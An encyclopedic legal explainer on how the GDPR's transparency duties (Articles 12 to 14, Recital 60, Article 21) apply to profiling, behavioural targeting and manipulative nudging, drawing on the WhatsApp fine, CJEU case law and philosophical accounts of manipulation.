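# GDPR transparency duties and the disclosure of automated manipulation

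## What do GDPR transparency, profiling and manipulation mean?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), is the European Union's main law on the use of information about people and has applied since 25 May 2018. Its transparency duties oblige organisations to tell people what they do with their data. Many online companies use this data to influence the same people, by predicting what someone is likely to want or overlook and choosing adverts, offers and screen layouts to match. Lawyers and regulators have not settled whether the transparency duties require a company to tell its users that it uses their data to nudge or manipulate them. The GDPR does not directly answer this question, and its list of definitions, in Article 4, covers profiling but neither nudging nor manipulation.

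### Who owes what to whom

The transparency duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Processing means doing almost anything with data, including collecting, storing, combining, using and deleting it. A shop that runs its own app is a controller. If it rents storage from a cloud company that acts only on its instructions, the cloud company is a processor, and the shop must still inform its customers. The customers are the data subjects, the people the data are about. Controllers usually provide the information that the GDPR requires in a privacy notice, which can be a text or a set of screens.

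The GDPR can apply to companies outside the EU. Article 3 covers any controller that processes personal data in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, wherever the processing takes place. It also covers controllers elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU, even for free, or that monitor how people behave there.

National supervisory authorities, such as the Irish Data Protection Commission, enforce the GDPR and can fine companies that breach it. They meet in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Article 29 Working Party. The EDPB issues guidelines and settles disputes between the authorities. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) gives the final interpretation of the GDPR.

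### Personal data, inferences and profiling

Article 4(1) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A name identifies someone, but so can location data or an online identifier, such as the code an advertising network assigns to a phone. A company can therefore hold personal data about people whose names it doesn't know.

The definition of personal data also covers conclusions that a company draws about a person. For example, a customer types in a delivery address, and the app records that the customer opened it at 23:10. From a few months of such records, a statistical model produces a score for how likely the customer is to buy on impulse. The customer never supplied that score and may not know it exists, but it is still information relating to an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the CJEU similarly held that personal data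 includes opinions and assessments as well as facts, so an examiner's comments on an Irish accountancy candidate's exam script were the candidate's personal data. The Court was applying the GDPR's predecessor, whose definition was nearly the same.

Producing the impulse score is profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person, for example to predict their interests, behaviour or reliability. Behavioural targeting is a further step, in which the company uses a profile of a person's past behaviour to choose adverts, offers or content for them. A company can profile people without targeting them, and the two steps can raise separate questions about what it has to tell people.

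The GDPR's 2016 definition of personal data still applies, but it is under negotiation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under one amendment, data would not necessarily count as personal even if someone could use them to identify an individual. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, October 2026) reported that the member states had agreed to keep the existing definition, while the European Parliament had yet to reach a position. Much behavioural targeting relies on identifiers without names, so a narrower definition could take some of it outside the GDPR.

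Every use of personal data also needs a legal basis from the list of six in Article 6. Three of them matter most for commercial services:

- Consent: the person freely agrees to a specific use, by a clear action, and can withdraw that agreement at any time.
- Contract: the controller needs the data to perform a contract with the person, as a shop needs an address to deliver a parcel.
- Legitimate interests: the controller, or someone else, has a lawful interest that requires the data, and the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh it.

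The consequences of poor transparency depend on the legal basis a controller uses for processing data. Consent is valid only if it is informed, so a controller that relies on consent but leaves out something essential may lose its permission to use the data as well as breach the duty to inform.

### The articles, and how much weight each kind of text carries

Six provisions carry most of the argument about disclosure.

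| Provision | What it does | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) | Sets the general principle that controllers must process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently | Always |
| Article 12 | Sets the manner of communication: concise, intelligible, easy to reach, in clear and plain language | Whenever a controller gives the required information or answers a request |
| Article 13 | Lists what a controller must tell people from whom it collects data, including its purposes and legal basis | At the moment of collection |
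| Article 14 | Lists what a controller must tell people when it gets their data elsewhere, including the source | Within a reasonable period, as a rule one month at most |
| Article 15 | Lets people find out whether a controller holds data about them, and obtain a copy and an account of its use | On request |
| Article 22 | Restricts automated decisions: those that a system makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person | When a controller makes such a decision |

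Articles 13 to 15 also require extra information about automated decisions, so the table includes Article 22, even though it is mainly a restriction.

All six are articles, which are the legally binding part of the regulation. The regulation is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States", so a company in Lisbon or Tallinn owes these duties even if no national statute repeats them. Before the articles come 173 recitals, paragraphs that explain what the legislators were trying to achieve. A court may use a recital to interpret an unclear article, but a recital creates no duty by itself. This matters for profiling because Recital 60 states broadly that people should learn of profiling and its consequences, while the lists in Articles 13 and 14 mention profiling only in connection with automated decisions.

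EDPB guidelines rank lower still formally. They set out how the authorities interpret the law, and a company that ignores them risks an investigation, but a court may disagree with them. A CJEU judgment binds national courts and authorities. Most such judgments begin when a national court is unsure what EU law means and asks the CJEU, which answers the point of law before the national court decides the case. A supervisory authority's fine falls somewhere between guidance and a judgment. It binds the company concerned unless a court overturns it, and it shows other companies how that authority interprets the rules.

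### Nudges, hypernudges and manipulation

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the word "nudge" popular with a 2008 book of that title. They define a nudge as any feature of the setting in which people choose (the "choice architecture") that predictably alters their behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. Their stock example is a cafeteria whose manager puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake. More people then take fruit, though everyone can still have cake at the same price.

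Nudges work because people make many decisions quickly and without much reflection. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) describes some evidence that patients more readily choose an operation with a "90% survival rate" than one with a "10% fatality rate", though the risk is the same. Some defenders of nudging argue that because a surgeon has to word the risk one way or the other, choosing the wording deliberately cannot be manipulative. *The Ethics of Manipulation* replies that passengers on a crowded train inevitably bump into each other, but this does not excuse someone who uses the crush to shove a rival out of the door.

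The cafeteria treats every customer alike, but software can treat each user differently. Karen Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, compares a speed hump with the navigation in Google Maps, both of which steer drivers without compelling them. The hump is the same for every vehicle, including ambulances. The navigation system tracks the individual car and the surrounding traffic, and when a driver ignores a suggestion, it works out a new one from the car's new position. Yeung, a legal scholar, coined "hypernudge" for this second type of influence, which is networked, personalised and continuously updated. Such a system adjusts what a person sees in response to that person's behaviour and to trends across all users. It also sends data back to the designer, who can use them for other purposes, and it can reach millions of people at once.

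Yeung separates these techniques from automated decision-making, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. When a system ranks search results or suggests a purchase, the person still makes the choice, but in an environment that somebody else has tailored to them. The distinction will matter for Article 22, whose restrictions concern automated decisions.

None of this settles when a nudge becomes manipulation. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives an influential answer, defining manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. The paper distinguishes it from persuasion, which openly offers reasons or incentives, and from coercion, which removes every acceptable alternative but leaves its victims aware of what is happening to them. Manipulation works because its targets do not see or understand the influence.

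Susser and colleagues argue for this with two stories about someone who loves martinis but should not drink. In the first, friends parade excellent martinis in front of this person, who gives in. That may be unkind, but the person knew about the pressure and could weigh it. In the second, friends secretly arrange for articles about alcohol and weight gain to appear in the person's social media feeds, and the person stays sober. The outcome is better, but they count only the second case as manipulation, because the person did not know about the friends' influence. They argue that once people know somebody is trying to influence them, they take that into account when deciding.

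Susser and colleagues look for three features in actual business practices: the influence is hidden, it exploits a weakness in how people decide, and it targets particular people. Of these, only hiddenness is strictly necessary. Targeting makes the manipulation worse because a company that knows a person's specific weakness can exploit it more effectively. They also require intent, which is hard to apply when nobody designed the influence.

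Sunstein defines an influence as manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. This definition does not require the influence to be hidden. He accepts that most manipulation is hidden but doubts that anyone can say precisely what would have to be revealed for an influence to stop being manipulative. Graphic health warnings on cigarette packets, for example, work partly through disgust, which raises the question of whether a government must explain the psychology of disgust on the packet to avoid manipulating people. Susser and colleagues answer that it need not, because people can act on reliable assumptions about why things are as they are, and anyone who sees the picture understands roughly why it is there and how it works. If it turned out that the alcohol lobby had paid for the warnings to move smokers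 on to drink, the influence would be hidden in their sense. They add that the word "sufficiently" in Sunstein's definition introduces its own value judgement.

Ordinary usage gives Sunstein some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people commonly call guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure manipulation, even though these are hard to miss while they are happening. Susser and colleagues would class an open guilt trip as coercion if the target cannot resist it and as a bad reason if the target can. This is consistent, but it excludes much of what people normally call manipulation. Some philosophers treat manipulation as trickery and others as pressure short of coercion, and *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a survey of attempts to define it, suggests that no definition may capture it. Most of these views fit a loose definition of manipulation as influence that exploits weaknesses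 in a person's decision-making, usually without the person noticing.

This disagreement affects how much a transparency law can do about manipulation. If manipulation is hidden by definition, effective disclosure ends it, because a user who understands what the company is doing and why may still feel pressured but is no longer being influenced covertly. A duty to disclose would then nearly solve the problem. On Sunstein's definition, a company could disclose everything and still manipulate users, because a technique can leave them too little room for reflection even after they have read a full description of it. Lawmakers who accept that definition would need to limit the technique itself.

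Even on the view that manipulation is hidden influence, disclosure has to reach the person in a usable form. The martini drinker was aware of the pressure while deciding, whereas a sentence in a privacy notice that a user scrolled past months earlier does little to make an influence visible.

### Two questions that people often confuse

A company can manipulate people through the notice or consent screen itself, for example by making "accept" a bright button and hiding "refuse" three menus down. Designers and regulators use the term "deceptive design pattern", or "dark pattern", for an interface that steers users into unintended or harmful choices. *Power and dignity* (Zardiashvili, 2024), a doctoral thesis on behavioural advertising in the EU, describes manipulative cookie banners as standard industry practice. The complaint is that the company used unfair means to obtain agreement or to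 keep people from understanding.

A company can also present a faultless consent screen but manipulate people elsewhere in the service, through the timing of an offer or the wording of an alert. Redesigning the screen would not remove that influence. A lawyer then has to establish whether the company must tell people about it.

Zardiashvili distinguishes between the stage when consumers agree to exchange their attention, time and data for a service and the stage when they see adverts. Deceptive consent screens belong to the first stage. Undisclosed manipulation elsewhere in a service typically happens later, although the company may have to describe it, if at all, when it collects the data. A ruling that a cookie banner was deceptive therefore does not establish that a company must disclose how it times its offers.

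### A countdown at 23:30

For example, a shopping app logs when its users browse and what they buy. One user often opens it late at night, and the app infers from this that the user buys on impulse. At 23:30 it shows that user an offer with a countdown clock. The offer expires when the clock reaches zero, so nothing the app displays is false. The company writes in its privacy notice that it uses customer data "to personalise offers", but it does not mention impulse buying or the time of day.

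The browsing log and the inference are both personal data. Drawing the inference is profiling, and choosing this user for the offer is behavioural targeting. The inference could also form part of what marketing researchers call a persuasion profile. Following earlier work, *EU Consumer Protection 2.0* (Helberger, Lynskey and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a set of estimates of how well different techniques of influence would work on one individual. The neutral term for the whole practice is personalised influence, which means using a person's data to choose how, when or with what message to influence that person, whether or not the practice is manipulative.

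The user can see the clock but not why it appeared to them or why it appeared at that hour. On the hidden-influence account, any manipulation lies in hiding those reasons. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Uber sent drivers who tried to log off messages such as "you're $10 away from making $330!" They judge that this was not manipulative, because it was neither hidden nor significantly targeted. They would worry if the messages were timed, without the drivers' knowledge, to moments when bills were coming due. The shopping app does the same, but targets impulsiveness rather than debt. If it also learned from each ignored offer and tried a different hour the next night, it would be a hypernudge in Yeung's sense.

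Suppose instead that every visitor sees the same countdown, whatever time they arrive, and the shop uses no personal data to show it. Shoppers know that shops set deadlines to hurry them, so on the hidden-influence account little of the influence is hidden. On Sunstein's account the countdown may still leave too little room for reflection, and an impulsive visitor who arrives at 23:30 feels much the same pressure as the user whom the app picked out. However, as Zardiashvili notes, the GDPR applies to advertising only to the extent that it involves personal data. The shop must still explain how it uses its customers' names and payment details, but its GDPR transparency duties do not cover the countdown.

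## What does Article 12 itself require?

In the shopping app's privacy notice, the company says only that it uses customer data "to personalise offers". That phrase is vague, and it leaves out that the app looks for people who buy on impulse. Article 12 of the GDPR deals with the vagueness. Other articles, mainly Articles 13 to 15, set out what people are entitled to know, and they determine whether the company had to mention impulse buying at all.

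### Form in one article, content in others

Article 12(1) requires a controller to provide "any information referred to in Articles 13 and 14" in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, using clear and plain language". The same standard applies to communications under Articles 15 to 22, which give people rights over their data, and under Article 34, which covers data breaches. The duty to give the information comes from those articles, and Article 12 governs how the controller gives it.

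None of Article 12's eight paragraphs adds to what a company must reveal about its use of data. Paragraphs 3 and 4 do require it to tell people a few things about how it handles their requests, such as why it has refused one.

Article 12 alone does not establish that the app must disclose its search for impulsive customers. That duty would need a basis in Articles 13 to 15 or in the general principle of fair and transparent processing in Article 5(1)(a). If the duty exists, Article 12 requires the company to make the disclosure clear and easy to find. If it does not, the company can omit the search and still have a notice that is short, clear and easy to find.

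*General Requirements for the Information (Article 12 GDPR)*, a legal commentary, interprets Article 12(1) as requiring information to be precise as well as intelligible, and precise information must be correct and complete. Completeness covers only the information that Articles 13 and 14 already require, so it adds no new item to disclose. Correctness could matter more for personalised influence. On this reading, a company would breach Article 12 if it claimed to send offers at random times but chose the hour from an impulse score, even if it made the claim in plain language.

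### Requests, deadlines and fees

Much of Article 12 concerns people who ask a company for something, such as what it has inferred about them. Article 12(2) requires the company to make it easy for people to exercise their rights. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679* (2017) give the example of a health service that offers web and paper forms but still accepts requests by letter and email. A company can refuse a request if it demonstrates that it cannot identify the person asking, for instance because it knows its users only by a device code.

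Under Article 12(3), the company has one month, until 3 April, to tell the customer what it has done about the request. It can take two more months, until 3 June, if the complexity or number of requests makes this necessary, but it must tell the customer about the delay and the reasons for it by 3 April. If the company decides not to act, Article 12(4) requires it to explain why by 3 April and to tell the customer that they can complain to a supervisory authority or go to court.

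Article 12(5) requires companies to provide all this free of charge. If a request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", particularly because it is repetitive, the company can charge a reasonable fee or refuse to act, but it must prove that the request fits that description. The Article 29 Working Party adds that a company cannot make the information conditional on a purchase.

Article 12(6) lets the company ask for further information if it has reasonable doubts about the identity of the person making a request. Under Article 12(1), people can ask for information orally if they prove their identity by other means. The Working Party applies that condition only to answers about a particular person's data, because prospective customers should be able to hear the general notice without identifying themselves.

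Articles 12(7) and 12(8) provide for standardised icons that give a "meaningful overview" of the processing. Icons shown on a screen must be machine-readable. The European Commission may decide what information the icons present and how they are standardised. In the Working Party's view, icons can accompany the required information but not replace it, and they will work only if people across the EU recognise them, which calls for extensive research beforehand. All of these rules still apply unchanged while the Digital Omnibus remains a proposal.

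### What the adjectives mean in practice

The Working Party's guidelines (WP260), last revised in April 2018, explain each adjective in Article 12(1).

"Concise" means short enough to prevent "information fatigue", with privacy information kept separate from contract terms. Information is "intelligible" if an average member of the intended audience would understand it, so a service for working professionals can assume more knowledge than a service for children. A company that is unsure can test its notice on a panel of users. "Easily accessible" means that people do not have to search for the information. The Working Party expects a clearly visible link on every page of a website, and suggests that in an app the notice should never be more than "two taps away". A link whose colour makes it hard to notice fails this test, and here Article 12 overlaps with the rules on deceptive design patterns.

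Clear and plain language excludes abstract wording that leaves room for different interpretations. The Working Party advises companies to avoid "may", "might", "some", "often" and "possible". A company that uses such words should be able to show why it could not avoid them and why they do not make the processing unfair. One of the Working Party's examples of a bad sentence is close to what the shopping app wrote:

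> "We may use your personal data to offer personalised services"

The reader cannot tell what the personalisation involves. In a good version, the company writes "We will retain your shopping history" and explains that it will use details of past purchases to suggest other products it thinks the customer will like. The reader then knows which data the company uses and that the suggestions are targeted.

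Even the good sentence does not mention any technique of influence. It would be just as plain if the company also timed each suggestion to reach customers when they were tired. To criticise the sentence for leaving out the timing, a lawyer would have to show that the timing is part of something Article 13 requires the company to disclose, such as the purposes of the processing.

Article 12(1) calls for particular care with information addressed to a child. According to the Working Party, a company that targets children, or should know that many of them use its service, has to choose a vocabulary, tone and style that children recognise as meant for them. Children keep their right to such information even when a parent has consented for them, although a company may inform the parents of those too young to read. Companies should also take account of people with disabilities and other vulnerable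 users. This part of the guidelines is concerned with whether these groups can understand the information and does not address whether they are easier to influence.

The Working Party acknowledges an "inherent tension" between giving people everything the GDPR requires and keeping it concise. It recommends a layered notice for websites. The first screen gives the purposes of the processing, the controller's identity and the person's rights, with links to the details. The full text must also be available in one place. The guidelines also describe "just-in-time" notices, such as a short explanation beside the box where a customer types a phone number. Such a notice could in principle appear next to the countdown at 23:30, when the customer is deciding, but the guidelines present it as an option and their example concerns data collection.

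### Consequences and surprises

Beyond style, the Working Party also wants companies to spell out the most important consequences of "complex, technical or unexpected data processing" separately and in unambiguous language, that is, what kind of effect the processing will actually have on the person (WP260). The first layer of a notice should also cover the processing that affects people most and any processing that could surprise them.

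The Working Party applies this thinking to all profiling, not just to the automated decisions that Article 22 restricts. It also holds that a company that plans to infer data about people must tell them so, including which categories of inference it will use. A shopping app that followed this advice would have to mention its impulse score in some form. To describe the effect on customers honestly, it would have to say that offers will arrive when they are likely to buy without much thought, which comes close to disclosing the influence itself.

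The Working Party's advice to explain the consequences of processing has a weaker legal basis than the lists of required information in Articles 13 and 14. The Working Party says this explanation should be given "as well as" the listed information. It relies on the principle of fairness and on Recital 39, which says people should be told about the risks of processing, and it accepts that parts of the recital go beyond what the two articles explicitly cover. Article 5(1)(a) makes fairness binding, but the recital is not binding, and a court could decide that fairness does not require a separate statement of consequences. A company could also describe an effect ("you will see more limited-time offers") without explaining why it chose that customer.

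### The WhatsApp decision

The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) applied these rules item by item in a decision against WhatsApp. Its summary, *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* (2021), describes an inquiry that began in December 2018 and covered both users and non-users. Eight other authorities objected to the DPC's draft, and the dispute went to the European Data Protection Board, which ordered changes, including a higher fine. The DPC had planned to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, according to *Key Takeaways from DPC's Inquiry into WhatsApp's Transparency Measures* by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. In August 2021, the DPC fined WhatsApp €225 million, reprimanded it and ordered it to correct the failures.

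In the full decision, *WhatsApp Ireland Ltd August 2021* (2021), the DPC examined individual items from Article 13, considering separately what information WhatsApp had provided and how. *WhatsApp decision considers scope of transparency obligations under the GDPR*, by another law firm, A&L Goodbody, goes through the DPC's findings. The main findings divide as follows.

| Item in Article 13 | Content | Form |
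|---|---|---|
| Identity and contact details of the controller | Adequate | Adequate |
| Purposes and legal basis | Users could not tell which data served which purpose on which legal basis | Also a breach of Article 12(1) |
| Recipients of the data | Users could not tell which data went to which recipients | Scattered across the terms of service, the privacy policy and other texts |
| Transfers outside the EU | No definite statement of whether a Commission decision approving the destination's data protection existed | WhatsApp wrote that it "may" rely on one "if applicable" |
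| Storage after a user deletes an account | No meaningful criteria | No separate breach |
| Right to withdraw consent | Left out that withdrawal does not affect earlier processing | Missing from the section on users' rights, where people would look |
| Right to complain to an authority | Adequate | Clear, but in a confusing place |

A&L Goodbody also notes that the DPC recognised only "a very limited discretion" for controllers in how they word and deliver the information. The DPC's own staff struggled with the notice. The Journal's *'Patent ambiguity'* (2021) quotes the decision as calling the search through WhatsApp's linked pages a "needlessly frustrating exercise". WhatsApp had argued that it was being transparent by saying it might rely on different legal bases in different circumstances. The commissioner, Helen Dixon, was surprised that the company took "patent ambiguity to represent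 transparency".

WhatsApp's better argument was that Article 13(1)(c) explicitly requires only the purposes and the legal basis. The DPC also wanted to see which data WhatsApp used in which operation, with clear links between the data, operations, purposes and legal basis, and it rejected the argument. If the courts uphold the DPC's interpretation, the shopping app would have to say that it uses the browsing log to choose offers, and "to personalise offers" would not be enough. It would still be debatable whether the app had to mention impulsiveness.

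The EDPB separated form from content less sharply. In *Binding decision 1/2021* (2021), it overruled the DPC, which had accepted WhatsApp's account of its legitimate interests. WhatsApp had listed interests such as "providing measurement, analytics, and other business services". The EDPB compared this wording with the bad examples in WP260 and found that it lacked the clarity that Article 13(1)(d) requires. Clarity thus became part of the duty to provide the information, so a company that describes a listed item too vaguely may have failed to provide it at all. The comparison also gave WP260 more practical weight than its status as guidance suggests. However, the EDPB enforced an item already listed in Article 13 and did not add a new one.

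WhatsApp gave non-users less information than it gave users. With a user's permission, it reads the phone numbers in the user's address book to find out which contacts already have the app, and some of these numbers belong to people who have never used it. WhatsApp maintained that it was only a processor acting for its users. The DPC disagreed because WhatsApp alone made the main decisions about this processing. It found that WhatsApp owed non-users information under Article 14 and had given them none. Users, by comparison, were missing over 41% of the information that Article 13 requires, according to the EDPB.

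WhatsApp's fine was divided among the separate duties, so the poor form of its disclosures carried its own penalty. Euronews' *Ireland fines WhatsApp €225m for breaking EU data protection rules* (2021) quotes the breakdown as €30 million for Article 12, €30 million for Article 13, €75 million for Article 14 and €90 million for the transparency principle in Article 5(1)(a). The €90 million rests on a finding that the EDPB told the DPC to add. In a statement that the European Federation of Data Protection Officers reprinted as *EDPB requests that Irish SA amends WhatsApp decision*, the EDPB explained that a breach of Articles 12 to 14 does not always breach the transparency principle, but that these breaches were grave and extensive enough to do so.

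On manipulation, the DPC's WhatsApp decision is useful mainly as a guide to how much detail the authorities expect. WhatsApp's failures under Articles 13 and 14 all concerned information that those articles list. The DPC found that WhatsApp made no automated decisions of the kind Article 13(2)(f) covers, so the DPC did not have to consider what an explanation of one should contain.

### Where the litigation stands

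WhatsApp called the fine "entirely disproportionate" and went to court in two places. In Luxembourg, it asked the General Court, the lower of the CJEU's two courts, to annul the EDPB's decision. The General Court dismissed the action in December 2022 without examining the substance. It reasoned that the EDPB's decision was only an intermediate step and that WhatsApp could challenge the final Irish decision before a national court.

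The Court of Justice reversed that order on 10 February 2026 in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026). It held that the EDPB's decision affected WhatsApp directly, because it definitively settled the EDPB's position and left the Irish authority no discretion over the result. The case went back to the General Court, which must rule on the merits, including whether WhatsApp infringed the GDPR. The February judgment establishes only that companies can challenge such decisions in the EU courts.

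Insurance Journal (2023) reported that WhatsApp was also appealing against the fine in the Irish courts. The General Court is reviewing the EDPB's decisions, including its findings on legitimate interests and Article 5(1)(a) and its instruction to raise the fine. According to The Journal, other authorities did not contest most of the DPC's findings. Those uncontested findings are primarily a matter for the Irish courts, so much of the DPC's interpretation of Articles 12 and 13 could stand even if WhatsApp wins in the General Court.

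Irish data protection fines become payable only after a court confirms them, so an appeal can postpone payment for years. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reported in September 2026 that the DPC had fined companies a total of about €4.5 billion, of which they had paid barely €20 million.

### The 2026 coordinated action

Each year the EDPB picks a topic for national authorities to examine in parallel, and in October 2025 it chose the duties of transparency and information for 2026. The action began on 19 March 2026 with 25 participating authorities (EDPB, 2026). They are checking how controllers in different sectors comply with Articles 12, 13 and 14. The authority in the German state of Brandenburg, for example, is concentrating on recruitment agencies. Some authorities are opening enforcement cases, while others are gathering facts first and may follow up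 later. The EDPB's announcement does not single out profiling or behavioural targeting.

The authorities planned to compare their findings in the second half of 2026 and then draft a joint report for the EDPB to adopt. No joint report had appeared by early December. The previous action, on the right to erasure, ran during 2025, and the EDPB adopted the report on it in 2026, so the transparency results may not come out before 2027.

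## What must a company tell people about profiling and targeted advertising?

The lists of required disclosures in Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR have no separate entry for targeted advertising or for profiling as such. How much the shopping app must disclose about its search for impulsive customers therefore depends mainly on entries that apply to any use of personal data, such as the requirement to state the purposes of that use.

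### The items that bear on targeting

Article 13 also applies when a controller collects data by observing people. In *Storstockholms Lokaltrafik* (2025), the CJEU applied it to body-camera footage that ticket inspectors took of passengers, even though the passengers did not actively supply any data. An app's browsing log is similarly collected by observation. A customer list bought from a data broker falls under Article 14 instead.

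| What the controller must state | Article 13 | Article 14 | Possible example in the shopping app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposes and legal basis | Yes | Yes | Choosing offers from past purchases, with consent |
| The legitimate interest, if the controller relies on one | Yes | Yes | Selling more to existing customers |
| Recipients, or categories of recipient | Yes | Yes | An advertising network |
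| Categories of data | Not listed | Yes | Estimated household income |
| Source of the data | Not listed | Yes | A data broker |
| Right to object | Yes | Yes | A customer can refuse marketing |

A company must always give the Article 13 information when it collects the data. Under Article 14 it has at most one month, but the deadline can be much earlier. If the company uses the data to contact the person, it must inform them by the first message, and if it plans to pass the data on, it must inform them by the time it first does so. A shop that buys a mailing list on Monday and sends offers on Thursday must therefore inform the people on the list by Thursday.

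Both articles also apply when a company decides to use personal data for a new purpose. Suppose the company behind the app recorded delivery times to schedule its couriers and later decides to search the same records for impulsive buyers. It must tell customers about the new purpose before it starts the search.

Leaving out required information can make the processing itself unlawful. In *Mousse* (2025), the French rail retailer SNCF Connect required customers to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when they bought a ticket, so that it could personalise its commercial messages. The CJEU held that the company could not rely on a legitimate interest if it had not told customers about that interest when it collected the data. In a 2024 case about games on Facebook, the CJEU held that consumer associations can sue over missing information on the purposes of the processing and the recipients of the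 data.

A notice can list categories of recipients instead of naming them, though the Article 29 Working Party prefers names. Someone who makes a request under Article 15 can normally insist on the names, as the CJEU held in *Österreichische Post* (2023). Replacing customers' names with codes does not remove the duty to disclose recipients. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), an EU body had sent coded comments from bank shareholders and creditors to the consultancy Deloitte. The CJEU held that the duty to mention Deloitte depended on whether the EU body could identify the people when it collected their data, regardless of whether Deloitte could. The case arose under the parallel rules for EU institutions, but the same reasoning would require the app to disclose an advertising network that receives only coded records.

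### How specific a purpose must be

Article 5(1)(b) requires controllers to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". In a 2013 opinion on the GDPR's predecessor, the Working Party wrote that "improving users' experience" and "marketing purposes" would usually be too vague without more detail. A purpose should be precise enough for people to tell which uses of their data it covers. "Improving your experience" excludes almost nothing, since it could describe a faster checkout, a recommendation system or a score of how impulsive each customer is.

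The shopping app could write this instead:

> "We use your browsing and purchase history to choose which discounts you see and when you see them."

Customers would then know which data the app uses and that it chooses both the discount and its timing for each of them. They could also object if the app started using the same history to set prices. How much detail a company must give depends on the processing. The Working Party expected less detail from a small local shop than from a large online retailer that analyses its customers to personalise offers.

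The precise sentence still does not mention impulse buying. A company could argue that its purpose is to sell goods through personalised discounts and that exploiting impulsiveness is only a method. A critic could answer that finding and exploiting people's moments of weakness is a purpose in itself. The GDPR does not define "purpose", and whether companies must disclose nudging depends largely on which view is right.

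### Data that a company creates itself

The wording of Articles 13 and 14 fits inferred data poorly. The app calculates the impulse score from its records, so it neither collects the score from the customer nor obtains it from a "source" the way it obtains a broker's list. If neither article applied to the score, the app would have to explain its use of the browsing log but might not have to mention that the score exists.

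The CJEU narrowed this gap in *Másdi* (2024), a case about COVID-19 immunity certificates in Hungary. It held that Article 14 covers all data the controller has not collected from the person, including data it generates itself. An impulse score is such data, so the app's operator would have to disclose the category of data within a month of creating it, which means telling customers that it holds predictions about them.

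There is some room to argue about how the judgment applies to commercial profiling, because it concerned a public authority and an exception for data that the law requires controllers to obtain or disclose. An advertiser could also argue that a score calculated from Article 13 data is just another use of that data, though the Court's wording does not support such a distinction. It is harder to say how precise the category must be, since the Working Party advises controllers to disclose categories of inference but does not specify how narrow they should be. "Predictions about your shopping preferences" and "an estimate of how easily you buy on impulse" could describe the same score, but only the second would alert customers to what the app is looking for.

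### Does Recital 60 create a duty?

Recital 60 goes further than the GDPR's lists of required disclosures. It says fair and transparent processing requires controllers to tell people about the processing and its purposes. Controllers should also provide any further information "necessary to ensure fair and transparent processing", given the circumstances and context. Its third sentence says people should be "informed of the existence of profiling and the consequences of such profiling". Unlike Article 13(2)(f), which concerns automated decisions, this sentence sets no threshold, so it would cover an impulse score that only affects which discount someone sees.

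Recital 60 cannot create this duty on its own, because the CJEU has held since *Nilsson* (1998) that the preamble to an EU law cannot justify departing from the law's provisions. The dispute is therefore about whether a binding article already contains the duty.

Companies that want to disclose less can cite the wording of Article 13(2)(f), which requires controllers to reveal "automated decision-making, including profiling, referred to in Article 22(1) and (4)". The limit to Article 22 would have little effect if every controller had to disclose all profiling anyway. Companies can also cite the legislative history. In March 2014, the European Parliament voted for a version in which the list of required information included the existence of profiling and its expected effects. The final regulation omits this item from the list and puts similar words in the recital, which suggests that the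 legislators considered a general duty and chose not to enact it.

Those who favour disclosure rely on the binding principle of fairness and transparency in Article 5(1)(a). On this view, Recital 60 explains what that principle means for profiling rather than adding a duty. The Working Party took this position in its guidelines on profiling, last revised in February 2018. It wrote that a company that profiles people and makes decisions from the profile must make both facts clear, even if Article 22 does not apply. Article 13(2)(f) also gives some support, because it requires an explanation of the system's logic "at least" for Article 22 decisions, which implies that other cases may call for one.

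The argument that companies must disclose profiling is fairly strong because it does not depend on the recital alone. A company would find it difficult to describe the purpose of building customer profiles accurately without mentioning the profiles, and *Másdi* brings the resulting data within Article 14. The duty to explain the consequences of profiling has less support. For profiling outside Article 22, the same Working Party guidelines describe explaining the logic, significance and consequences as good practice, but they still require the company to provide enough information to make the processing fair. The CJEU has not decided whether fairness requires a company to explain the consequences of ordinary targeting.

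### The right to object to direct marketing

Article 21(2) lets people object at any time to the use of their data for direct marketing, including related profiling. They don't have to give a reason, and the company must stop. For other processing based on legitimate interests, people have to give grounds relating to their own situation, and the company can sometimes continue.

Under Article 21(4), a controller must explicitly tell people about the right to object no later than its first communication with them, and must present the right "clearly and separately from any other information". A sentence in the middle of a long privacy notice would not be enough. The shopping app could show a short message about the right, with a button to object, on the screen where it first shows a personalised offer.

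The GDPR does not define direct marketing. In *StWL* (2021), the CJEU applied the term to adverts placed among the messages in free email accounts, although the advertising system chose the recipients at random. The case was about the ePrivacy Directive, the EU's separate law on electronic communications. An offer an app shows to one selected customer is at least as direct. A customer who objected could therefore stop the app from calculating an impulse score for marketing, even without knowing that the score existed. Article 21(4) requires the company to tell customers that they can object, but not what their profiles contain.

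### When a platform and an advertiser act together

The company that advertises on social media is usually not the one that holds most of the data about the people it wants to reach. The EDPB's Guidelines 8/2020 on the targeting of social media users, final since April 2021, explain who must inform those people. In one example, a shoe retailer asks a platform to show an advert to single men aged 30 to 45 and never learns who they are. The EDPB still treats the two companies as joint controllers, because the retailer chooses the audience and the platform provides the means of reaching it. They are jointly responsible for selecting the audience, showing the advert and reporting the results, but not for everything else the platform does with its users' data.

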